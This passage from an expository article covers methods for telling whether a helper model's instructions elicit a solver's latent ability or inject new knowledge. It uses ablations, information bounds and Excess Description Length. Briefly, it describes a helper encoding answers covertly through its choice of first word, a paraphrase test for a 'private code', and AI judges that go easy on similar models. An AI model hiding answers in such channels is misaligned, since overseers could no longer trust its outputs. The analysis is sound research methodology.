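The two Qwen mathematics models are the best evidence for elicitation here. The helper scores 7.8 points lower than the solver on MATH, yet the solver did better with the helper's instructions than with direct prompting. On GSM8K, where the gap is 10.4 points, the method did not beat all the alternatives, but the solver started at 95.2% and had little room to improve.

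Even so, the helper may be able to solve some problems that the solver can't. The solver fails 16.4% of MATH problems. If the two models' errors were independent, the helper would solve 75.8% of these, or 12.4% of the whole test. Related models probably fail on many of the same problems, so the true figure is likely lower, but we can't calculate it from the models' average scores.

The result on HH-RLHF is harder to interpret. The helper was a general model with 0.5 billion parameters, the main solver was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two small reward models scored the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The percentage improvement depends on where the scale's zero is. A rise from 0.5 to 1.17 is an improvement of 134%, but if we add 2 to every score, the same rise becomes 27%. There is also no correct answer for the helper to pass on, so the equivalent control would be to have the same reward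 models score replies written by the helper itself. If those replies scored well, the solver might have gained by copying their tone or their refusals.

### Comparing the two models item by item

To find out whether a weaker helper knows answers that the solver lacks, experimenters have to run both models alone on every item. This sorts the items into four groups. They then count how many in each group the solver gets right with the instructions. Here is an invented test with 200 items:

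| Helper alone | Solver alone | Items | Right with instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 | +16 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 3 | +3 |
| Total | | 200 | 157 | +7 |

The helper gets 110 items right (55%) and the solver gets 150 (75%), or 157 with instructions. With instructions, the solver corrects 19 of its mistakes, but 16 of these are on items that the helper can answer itself, so the helper may have supplied the answers. The totals alone would suggest elicitation, because the helper is clearly weaker than the solver it improved.

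If the helper stated its answers, the stronger model would gain on the items that only the helper gets right. Good advice could also produce these gains, since a helper that understands a problem can better warn about its difficulties. Gains on items that both models get wrong on their own are more informative, because the helper's own answer would not have helped. These gains could come from elicitation, a fact or correct first step that the helper supplied, or luck.

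Items that the solver gets wrong only after receiving instructions are also informative. If the helper could not answer them, the solver may have repeated the helper's mistake, although a confusing instruction could have the same effect. If the helper could answer them, any answer it gave the solver would normally be correct, so the errors suggest that the instructions distracted the solver.

Suppose a referee saw both models' own answers and always picked a correct one if there was one. It would get 90 + 20 + 60 = 170 items right, the most that choosing between the two answers could achieve. The assisted solver's 157 is well below this, so the helper could have produced the whole improvement by giving the solver a second answer to choose from. An assisted score above 170 would rule out this explanation.

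With only 200 items, the total gain could easily be due to chance. The solver corrected 19 mistakes and made 12 new ones, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time if corrections and new mistakes were equally likely. The solver corrected 80% of its mistakes where the helper was right (16 of 20) but only 10% where the helper was also wrong (3 of 30), a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

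Difficulty may explain part of that difference, since items that neither model can solve are probably harder, and any kind of help will do less for them. A fairer comparison uses items that are equally hard for the solver. With ten unaided attempts per item, as in Ge and colleagues' experiment, one could take only the items the solver gets right once or twice and split them by whether the helper can solve them. If instructions still work far better where the helper knows the answer, difficulty is a poor explanation for the difference.

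The groups also depend on chance, because a model's answer to the same item can vary between attempts. A helper that is right half the time may fail an item when tested alone but solve it while writing the instruction. If it states the answer there, the stronger model can improve on items that both models supposedly get wrong. Sorting items by each model's majority answer over several attempts makes this less likely.

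### Repair, harm and copying rates

The repair rate, R, is the share of the solver's unaided mistakes that it gets right with the instructions. The harm rate, H, is the share of its unaided successes that it gets wrong with them. If B is its unaided accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 − B)R − BH.

The formula is exact because the solver can gain only on the share 1 − B of items it got wrong and lose only on the share B it got right. In the example, B = 150/200 = 0.75, R = 19/50 = 0.38 and H = 12/150 = 0.08. The change is 0.25 × 0.38 − 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.035, or 7 items out of 200.

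For a strong solver, even a low harm rate can outweigh the repairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gets 95.2% of GSM8K right. If instructions spoiled just over 5% of those answers, they would cancel the benefit of correcting every mistake it makes. This may be why GSM8K was the exception for this solver, but Ge and colleagues don't report repair and harm rates, so we can't tell.

Both rates need a baseline, because a solver that samples its answers will correct some mistakes and make new ones whenever it runs again. For example, a solver with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly will show repair and harm rates of 50% without any instructions. Experimenters should therefore run the solver unaided a second time and compare the resulting rates with those under the instructions.

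The copying rate is the share of the helper's mistakes on which the solver ends with the same wrong answer. In the example, the helper gets 90 items wrong. If the assisted solver gives the same wrong answer on 18 of them, the copying rate is 20%. Some of these matches would have happened without the instructions. On the divisibility problem, two models might both answer 14 because they both forgot the multiples of 7. If the solver already matched the helper's wrong answer on 6 items when it worked alone, the instructions added 12 matches, or about 13 percentage points.

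Copying is easiest to detect when there are many possible wrong answers. If both models write 4,817 where the answer is 4,871, the match is unlikely to be chance. On a yes-or-no test, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the copying rate is just the solver's error rate on the questions the helper gets wrong. A low copying rate is weak evidence against injection, since a solver that can check answers may adopt the helper's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

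How well a solver rejects a helper's mistakes may depend on how alike the two models are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct ones. Every judge was more lenient towards models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A solver deciding whether to trust an answer in its instructions does a similar job, so it may copy more mistakes from a helper of its own family.

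### Complementary knowledge in weak-to-strong training

Goel and colleagues also applied an item-by-item comparison to the kind of training Burns and colleagues studied, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. They asked whether the strong model improves because the labels elicit what it already knows, or because the weak model has "complementary knowledge" that the strong one lacks. Learning this complementary knowledge is injection in the sense used here.

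They began by measuring how similar the two models' mistakes are. The older measure that they build on needs only the four groups described above. In the invented test, the models are both right or both wrong on 120 of the 200 items, or 60%. If their errors were independent, we would expect 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%. The similarity is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

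(0.60 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.16.

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The experiment paired each of four weak models, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of three strong ones, with 7 to 9 billion. Each of the 12 pairs was trained on 15 datasets of two-option questions. The weak model was fine-tuned on true labels for half of the training items and then labeled the other half, and the strong model was fine-tuned on those labels. Across the 180 training runs, the strong model gained more when the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

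Much of that correlation arises because the strong model gains more when its supervisor is more accurate than it is. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35. This is still statistically significant by their test (p < 0.01), but similarity varied much more between datasets than between pairs on the same dataset, so the 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

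To separate the two explanations, they fine-tuned another copy of each strong model on true labels and treated it as the upper bound on elicitation. They then sorted the test items by whether this upper-bound model and the weak supervisor were right, and measured the accuracy of the model trained on weak labels in each group:

| Weak supervisor | Upper-bound model | Accuracy after training on weak labels | Goel and colleagues' interpretation |
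|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 97% | Either source |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% | Elicitation |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% | Complementary knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 12% | Random variation |

The 12% is a useful baseline for random variation, because fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of its predictions, and on a two-option question changing a wrong answer makes it right. Random variation probably accounts for a similar part of the 42.2%, which leaves about 30 points for complementary knowledge. On the items the strong model had trained on, its accuracy was 59% where only the weak supervisor was right and 56% where only the upper-bound model was right. It had learned many of the supervisor's labels, but on new items it behaved more like the upper-bound model.

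These percentages don't show how much each source added to the overall score, because the groups differ greatly in size. The strong models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, and training on weak labels raised this to 82.5%. The weak supervisors scored 79.2% and the upper-bound models 86.3%, while taking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 89.2%. So the supervisor alone was right on about 3% of items (89.2 − 86.3), and the upper-bound model alone on about 10% (89.2 − 79.2). Multiplying these shares by the accuracies in the table gives roughly 1 point of the final score from the first group and 7 from the second. Both were right on about 76% of items, where the comparison can't separate the sources. Some successes in every group also aren't gains, because the strong model could answer those items before any training.

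The "weak" supervisors in this experiment started out 4.1 points more accurate than the strong models because they had already been trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues also tried several weaker supervisors, but dropped them from the analysis after finding that on some tasks they scored below the strong model and made it worse. The results are therefore little evidence about supervisors that are worse at the task than the model they train.

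They also concern training on labels, not instructions. With per-item instructions, complementary knowledge could account for much more of the gain, because the helper can pass on what it knows about each test item. The upper-bound model, a copy of the solver fine-tuned on true answers to other items, would still be useful in such an experiment, because it would show which test items the solver can answer after practising the task. If the helper can answer an item that this model can't, a correct answer from the assisted solver is much more likely to come from injected knowledge than if we knew only that the original solver had failed the item.

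## Replacing, swapping and stripping the instructions

If the helper can answer some items that the solver fails, experimenters can't tell from the helper's score alone whether it passed those answers on. They can then change the instructions and measure how much of the gain remains. This is an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as removing one component of a system and rerunning the evaluation with the rest unchanged. Here, experimenters change one property of the instructions, such as their numbers or their match to the item, and keep the solver, the items and the checker the same.

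Dividing the gain that remains after an edit to the instructions by the original gain gives a fraction like the elicited share in the working definition. But no single edit removes exactly the content the solver lacked, so experimenters combine several conditions that each remove something different.

### What each condition isolates

Instructions usually add computation, because the helper writes a text and the solver may write a longer answer in response. The unaided solver should therefore get the same total amount of computation, for example by reasoning for longer or by taking the most common of several answers. This shows how much it can improve without instructions.

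A generic fixed instruction, such as "work step by step and check your answer", shows how much ordinary prompting adds. The experimenter writes it without looking at the test, so it contains no facts or tricks for the task, and nearly all of its effect is elicitation.

The next comparison is with the best fixed instruction found by an optimiser, a program that tries many texts on training items and keeps the one with which the solver scores highest. Like any fixed instruction, this text can include facts and shortcuts but can't be adapted to the item at hand. If the helper's instructions do better, that is probably because the helper has read the item. The optimiser should get as many training items and solver calls as the helper's training used, since a short search would make the helper look better than it is.

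An untrained helper also reads each item, but it hasn't been rewarded for the solver's success. Comparing it with the trained helper shows how much the reward added. As in Ge and colleagues' experiment, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from giving better advice or from stating more answers.

The solver can also write the instructions itself. One copy reads the item and writes instructions, and a fresh copy reads them and answers. Both copies have the same knowledge, so any gain comes from elicitation, provided the first copy had no tools or documents that the second lacks. If these instructions work as well as the helper's, the helper's effect can be explained without assuming that it supplied knowledge. If they work less well, the helper may have knowledge that the solver lacks, or it may have learned to write better instructions.

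Giving the solver an instruction that the helper wrote for another item removes only the match between instruction and item. It keeps the helper's style, its general advice and any shortcut it repeats across the test. The swap can also reveal stated answers. If the solver often gives the answer to the other item, the instruction contained that answer.

In stripping, an editor, usually another language model, deletes only the answers, numbers and named facts from the real instruction. The worked substitution in the divisibility problem might become "treat the case where n is not a multiple separately, and simplify the power first". The resulting fall in accuracy is an estimate of how much the deleted content contributed.

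A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the wording. If accuracy falls sharply, the solver was relying on particular phrases, perhaps a private code. If it doesn't, a code is less likely, but the helper may still be stating answers, because "the result is 28" is a paraphrase of "the answer is 28". The solver's gain with the full instruction is the total to divide.

### Dividing a gain

Here are invented results for one solver and one helper. Every condition after the first has the same computing budget.

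| Condition | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 40% |
| No instruction, equal computing effort | 44% |
| Generic fixed instruction | 46% |
| Best fixed instruction from an optimiser | 51% |
| Instruction from the untrained helper | 49% |
| Instruction the solver wrote for itself | 52% |
| Instruction written for another item | 47% |
| Real instruction without answers, numbers and named facts | 58% |
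| Paraphrase of the real instruction | 68% |
| Full instruction | 70% |

The total gain is 30 points. Extra effort accounts for 4 of them (from 40% to 44%), general prompting for 2, and the task-specific content of the best fixed instruction for 5. Guidance about the particular item adds 7 points when answers, numbers and named facts are removed. Restoring these details adds 10, and the helper's exact wording adds the last 2.

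The 6 points from effort and general prompting, 20% of the gain, are elicitation, although little of that improvement is due to the helper. The next 12 points are elicitation only if the optimiser found advice rather than shortcuts, and if the item-specific guidance pointed the solver to strategies it sometimes finds alone. Counting them raises the share to 60%. The 10 points from answers, numbers and named facts look like injection, but some may come from cues to knowledge the solver already has, such as the name of a familiar theorem. These results are compatible with an elicited share of anywhere from 20% to well over 60%.

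The other rows narrow this a little. The solver's own instructions raised its accuracy by 12 points without outside knowledge, so at least that much improvement was within its reach. The helper's gains may have come on different items, though, and an item-by-item comparison would check this. Reward training added 21 points to the 49% reached with the untrained helper, but that difference doesn't show what kind of content the training added.

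### Why the division isn't unique

The sizes of the parts depend on the order of the steps. In the example, item-specific guidance came first and added 7 points, then the answers, numbers and named facts added 10. Suppose the experimenter also tests the facts without the guidance, and the solver gets 55%. The facts now add 4 points to the best fixed instruction's 51%, and the guidance then adds 13. Together they add 17 points, 6 more than the sum of their separate gains of 7 and 4, because a fact helps more when the solver knows what to do with it.

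Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages each component's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 10 points to the guidance and 7 to the facts. This divides the total fairly, but the 6 shared points still don't belong to either component.

A swapped instruction can mislead the solver as well as withhold help. A solver that tries to use Fermat's little theorem on a geometry problem may do worse than it would with no advice. In the table, the full instruction beats the swapped one by 23 points, but part of that gap may come from misdirection rather than from the full instruction's content about the item. If misdirection lowers the swapped score by 5 points, the item-specific content adds only 18. The harm rate under swapped instructions gives some idea of the size of this effect. Swapping between similar items reduces the misdirection,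 but then the other item's facts may also help the solver.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) reports a real case of misdirection by a "skill", a file of reusable guidance for AI systems. One task was to replace missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value forward when less than 30% of a numeric column was missing. The model followed the notes and failed when they were in the prompt, but followed the task and passed without them.

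Stripping can remove too much or too little. If an editor deletes every number from "write n²⁰ as (n⁶)³ · n²", the remaining text may be unreadable, and the solver loses the structure of the argument along with the facts. An edited instruction can also still imply the answer. "Both cases contribute equally" contains no number, but a solver that has counted 14 values in one case needs only to double that count. Withholding information from the writer instead avoids leaving gaps in the text. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) does this with skills that a model writes from records of past attempts. In one condition, the writer sees which attempts succeeded, and in the other it sees the same records without those labels.

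Detecting small differences between conditions also requires many test items. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 items and 1.6 with 1,000. Comparing two conditions on the same items usually reduces the uncertainty, but the 2 points attributed to wording in the example are still weak evidence of an effect.

### Where the method came from

Researchers developed several of these controls to study prompts and worked examples that people had written. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories. Some described the task properly, some described a related task, and some described an unrelated one. Others added an irrelevant sentence,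 such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes, or no text.

The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. With a few labelled examples, they did about as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions, and usually far worse with no added text. Without examples, the 11-billion-parameter model T0++ distinguished between the categories of template on average. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether a sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%.

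These results are a good reason to include an irrelevant text among the controls, since a prompt can help for reasons other than its meaning. They are weaker evidence about a solver that only reads instructions, because the models tested with examples, apart from GPT-3, were trained on those examples and could have learned the task from them regardless of the template's wording.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the weights fixed and changed the examples. They put 16 solved examples in the prompt, then replaced the correct labels with random labels from the permitted set. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They ran each model both by predicting the label from the text and by measuring how well each label predicted the text.

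Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even examples with labels that were always wrong kept 92% to 100% of their benefit in three of four further tests. In the fourth, scores fell by nearly 10 points but stayed higher than with no examples.

Min and colleagues then changed other properties one at a time. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with direct prediction, but by at most 2 with the reverse method. The examples apparently worked mainly by showing the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. This looks mostly like elicitation, although the list of allowed answers is itself information about the task.

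Larger models changed the picture. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished "task recognition", in which examples remind a model of a task it already knows, from "task learning", in which it picks up a new rule from them. The distinction is close to the one between elicitation and injection. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, under three conditions:

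- Correct labels allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels leave only recognition, because the pairing of texts and labels is useless.
- Arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, with no description of the task, require learning. For example, positive reviews might get a 1 and negative ones a 0, with a new random assignment for each prompt.

Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models, but it barely rose with model size or more examples, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose steeply with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model scored as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels also widened as models grew. Min and colleagues had found only a small gap, but they ran most of their experiments on models with at most 13 billion parameters.

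A strong solver may therefore learn much more from its instructions than the 2022 results suggest. As with swapped instructions, the wider gap may include harm as well as lost information, because a model that can learn a rule from correct examples can also learn a wrong one from random labels. We also can't treat recognition and learning as separate quantities that add up, because Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities competed during training.

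### Curated and self-written guidance for agents

The largest recent comparison of written guidance is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from software engineering to natural science. Each task has a program that checks the result and a set of skills, meaning guidance that contributors chose or wrote, often with scripts and reference files. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

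The benchmark's rules resemble the stripped condition. A skill must apply to a whole class of problems and may not contain file names or constants from the task, the exact commands that solve it, or the expected output. An AI agent screens each submission for such leaks, and then human reviewers check it.

These rules exclude answers but allow facts, so much of the gain may still come from injected knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river flow records. The skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the function calls for it, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. As with Fermat's little theorem, this information could be a reminder or a new fact, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues also examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some skills specified the file format or mathematical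 property that the checking program tested, which comes close to a shortcut.

On three combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, and a second session tried to solve the task with them.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
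| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models could not write for themselves what the curated skills gave them, but this is weaker evidence of injection than it first appears. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never mentioned or opened the self-written skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the agent needed for the task. The low scores therefore reflect problems with finding and producing the skills as well as gaps in what the models knew.

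The clearest success of a self-written skill was a case of leakage. While writing guidance for a task about unstable web page layouts, the agent could inspect the page, and it listed the faulty components and every identifier that the checking program would look for. The solving agent then succeeded every time, while agents with the curated skill always failed. The writer and the solver were the same model, but their equal knowledge in the weights did not prevent injection because the writer had gathered new information from its surroundings.

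Other reports give smaller losses for self-written skills. According to *SoK* (2026), the loss in the benchmark's first version averaged 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (2026) measured a success rate of 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% without any skills. Skills from an optimiser reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for curated skills. The optimised skills were specific to each task, so the higher score could come from better advice or from more injected detail. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions against comparing numbers across versions of the benchmark, because some tasks and skills have changed.

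The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than skills would produce on an ordinary set of tasks, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the best-rated quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

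Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no control for the length of the added text. Huang included one, an equally long skill about setting up office supplies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a skill for each of four kinds of data-science work, and nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks. They passed 68.3% without a skill, 67.5% with the full skill, and 66.9% with the office-supplies skill. Removing the worked examples, the reference notes or both changed the pass rate by at most a percentage point. These differences are too small to show that any part of the skill helped. But the study had no expert-written skill to show that these tasks could reveal a benefit, and on 39 of the 56 the models nearly always passed or nearly always failed without help.

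*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared relevant skills with irrelevant ones of the same length. On programming and data tasks that the models could mostly do already, skills retrieved by keyword search helped no more than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 87% to 83% with the retrieved skills and to 84% with the irrelevant ones, so most of the harm came from the extra text. The researchers then wrote 260 tasks that depended on arbitrary rules, such as an invented checksum, and put each rule only in a skill. All four models scored 0% both alone and with irrelevant skills, but between 72% and 100% with the right skill. That gain must come from injected knowledge, because the models could not have worked out the invented rules by reasoning.

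## How much information an instruction can carry

Editing an instruction shows how much its content helped the solver. Experimenters can also calculate how much information an instruction can hold, since answers that don't fit in it can't explain the solver's gain.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits if every option is equally likely to be correct, so the answers to a thousand such questions take 2,000 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A fixed instruction of 50 tokens can therefore carry at most about 830 bits, which is too few for all thousand answers.

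The instruction can still hold many of the answers. If it listed 415 of them and the solver guessed the rest, the solver would get about 56% of the test right. An ideal code could reach about 76% by storing an imperfect list of all thousand answers. But such a code would look like 50 random tokens, and readable English holds much less information. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) count English at either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters or 40 words, so at those rates the instruction holds 200 to 400 bits, enough for 100 to 200 answers.

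A word limit on per-item instructions does not prevent answer leakage, because an instruction needs only 2 bits to give away the answer to a four-option question. A helper could signal the correct option by its choice of "Consider", "Notice", "Recall" or "Remember" as the first word. A whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10 bits, which is less than a single token can carry.

### Choosing an instruction by its test score

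Selection can let information about a test's answers into a fixed instruction even if its writer never sees the test. Suppose an experimenter writes K instructions, tries them all on the test and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice is a number from 1 to K, so it can leak at most log₂ K bits about the test, or 10 bits for 1,024 instructions.

Ten bits could state only five answers, worth at most half a percentage point on a thousand questions. Selection can inflate the score by much more, because it favours an instruction with slightly more lucky successes across the whole test. Arora and Zhang give the general rule that if k bits are enough to describe a model, its score on N test items will, with high probability, differ from its true accuracy by at most c√(k/N), where c is a small constant. A standard calculation gives c ≈ 0.59 for the average inflation, which limits it to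 5.9 points when k = 10 and N = 1,000.

The log₂ K limit applies only if the experimenter writes all K instructions before seeing any scores. An optimiser that revises its instructions after each score can learn something new about the test each time. Arora and Zhang explain that the possible inflation after t such attempts grows with √(t/N), compared with √(log t/N) when all attempts are fixed in advance.

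Their remedy is to count the bits in a description of the final product, regardless of how many attempts it took. The description must make sense to an imaginary expert who knew everything about the field when the test was created but has learned nothing since. For ResNet-152, a large image classifier, they needed between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted and what they assumed the expert knew. The model had an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 test images, and their upper bound on its true error rate ranged from 7.39% to 9.49%.

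The same method works for a fixed instruction, but it needs a very large test. A forty-word instruction at 10 bits per word carries 400 bits, which could inflate the score by an average of up to 5.3 points with 50,000 items and 37 points with 1,000. On a test of ordinary size, it is better to try the winning instruction on new items. Neither approach detects shortcuts, because an instruction like "pick the longest option" will also work on new items from the same source.

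### Information that a limited reader can use

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much a text reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty. This measure works badly for mathematics because the question already determines the answer. An ideal reader of the divisibility problem already knows that the answer is 28, so every instruction, even "The answer is 28", adds zero bits. But that same instruction can replace work that a real solver is unable to do.

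*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a reader with limited abilities. In the paper's example, an encrypted message carries as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes a text X, or no text (∅), and assigns a probability to every possible answer Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any rule in V can achieve:

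H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

The usable information in the text is the reduction in that cost:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. With a limited V, computation can create usable information, which it can't do in Shannon's theory. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who can't break codes, and working out half of a solution creates it for a solver that can only do the other half.

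A solver always has the question Q as well as the instruction Z. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a version of the measure for such cases:

I_V(Z → Y | Q) = H_V(Y | Q) − H_V(Y | Q, Z).

The reader has the question in both terms, so the instruction gets no credit for repeating it.

For a single item, the calculation needs only the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer with and without the instruction. The gain in bits is log₂(probability with / probability without). Here are invented probabilities of the answer 28 for the solver and for a much weaker reader:

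| Instruction | Solver | Gain | Weak reader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | | 0.05 | |
| "Check each case separately" | 0.40 | 1.0 bit | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fermat's little theorem | 0.50 | 1.3 bits | 0.05 | 0 |
| Worked substitution | 0.80 | 2.0 bits | 0.10 | 1.0 bit |
| "The answer is 28" | 0.95 | 2.2 bits | 0.90 | 4.2 bits |

The solver's column can't distinguish elicitation from injection. Stating the answer gives the solver only 0.2 bits more than the worked substitution does, because the solver already gave the answer a probability of 0.20 and no text can add more than log₂(1/0.20) = 2.3 bits. Comparing the two readers is more informative, because general advice helps only the reader that can act on it, while a stated answer helps both. The weak reader gains more from a stated answer because it started with a lower probability for that answer. Answer-recovery probes, separate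 models trained to guess the answer from the instructions, rely on a similar idea.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that an instruction can also have a negative value for a single item. If it lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.4, the solver loses 1 bit. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the average over all items can't be negative because the reader must be able to ignore the text. Real solvers often can't ignore it, so the average calculated from their own probabilities may well be negative, in which case it measures harm.

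These probabilities are difficult to estimate when the solver reasons at length before answering, because experimenters have to run it many times and count how often it succeeds. If it never succeeds unaided, its estimated probability is zero and the gain is infinite. Experimenters can set a minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose. An instruction that makes success certain gives a gain of 4.3 bits with a minimum of 1 in 20 and 10 bits with a minimum of 1 in 1,000.

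### Excess Description Length

Usable information describes what a text does for a reader whose abilities stay fixed. Donoway and colleagues propose a related measure for fine-tuning, which changes the model's abilities. Excess Description Length (EDL) is the amount of information a model has to absorb from its training examples to reach its final performance. It should be small if the capability was already latent in the model and large if it was absent.

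They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the correct answers, called labels. She sends Bob the label for each question in turn, using the model's current prediction to compress it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits. Before the next question, both train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical. As the model improves, the labels take fewer bits to send.

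The total cost of sending the labels is the minimum description length, MDL. Some of that cost would remain even with the fully trained model, because its predictions are still imperfect. EDL subtracts this part:

EDL = MDL − n × L,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the final model's average cost per label on new examples.

Suppose two models start at 2 bits per label on four-option questions and, after training on 100 examples, both end at 0.2 bits per label on new ones. Model A drops to 0.2 bits after one example, so encoding its training labels takes 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits, and its EDL is 21.8 − 20 = 1.8 bits. Model B improves slowly and averages 1.1 bits per label, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but B had to absorb 50 times as much information. A's result suggests elicitation, while B's suggests teaching,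 the paper's term for giving a model an ability it lacked.

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to explain how EDL behaves. When the labels are random, training can't improve predictions on new examples, so EDL is close to zero however long the model trains. Random labels are therefore a useful check on the measurement.

The "hypothesis collapse" model shows why one example can be enough for elicitation. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and an example fits only one of them. That example removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, even if its label is just yes or no. A pretrained model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might be unsure whether to reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". The model can already do the sum, and one example settles which kind of reply the user wants.

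In another toy model, a rule applies to only part of the data. If the rule saves 1 bit on 5% of the items, it saves only 0.05 bits per item on average, so a low average can hide a large gain in knowledge on a narrow topic. In a fourth model, learning a format such as "The answer is X" can cause a burst of improvement early in training that has little to do with the task, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself.

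The fifth represents teaching a task that depends on K separate concepts, with each example showing one at random. At first, the EDL per example rises as the model fills in the missing concepts. It peaks after about 1.79 × K examples and then falls, because further examples mostly repeat what the model has learned.

From these models and a set of experiments, the researchers derive signatures for the two kinds of learning:

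| Measurement | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the training set grows | Falls steadily | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL relative to the improvement | Small | Large |
| EDL per trainable parameter at which training a small set of weights falls behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 bits | More than 1 bit |

They report these patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a component skill in advance, such as multiplication, changed a later task's signature from teaching to elicitation and cut the information the model needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is the best evidence that the signatures track what a model already knows. *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the same measure to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and reports that a few bits in a single example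 are often enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance.

The signature can still mislead when there is little to teach. In the model with K concepts, a task with ten missing concepts reaches its peak after about 18 examples. An experimenter whose smallest training set has 50 examples would see only the fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation. The total EDL would also be small. Donoway and colleagues also caution that EDL depends on the training procedure and measures only how well a model predicts, whatever the reason for the improvement.

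### How few parameters are enough

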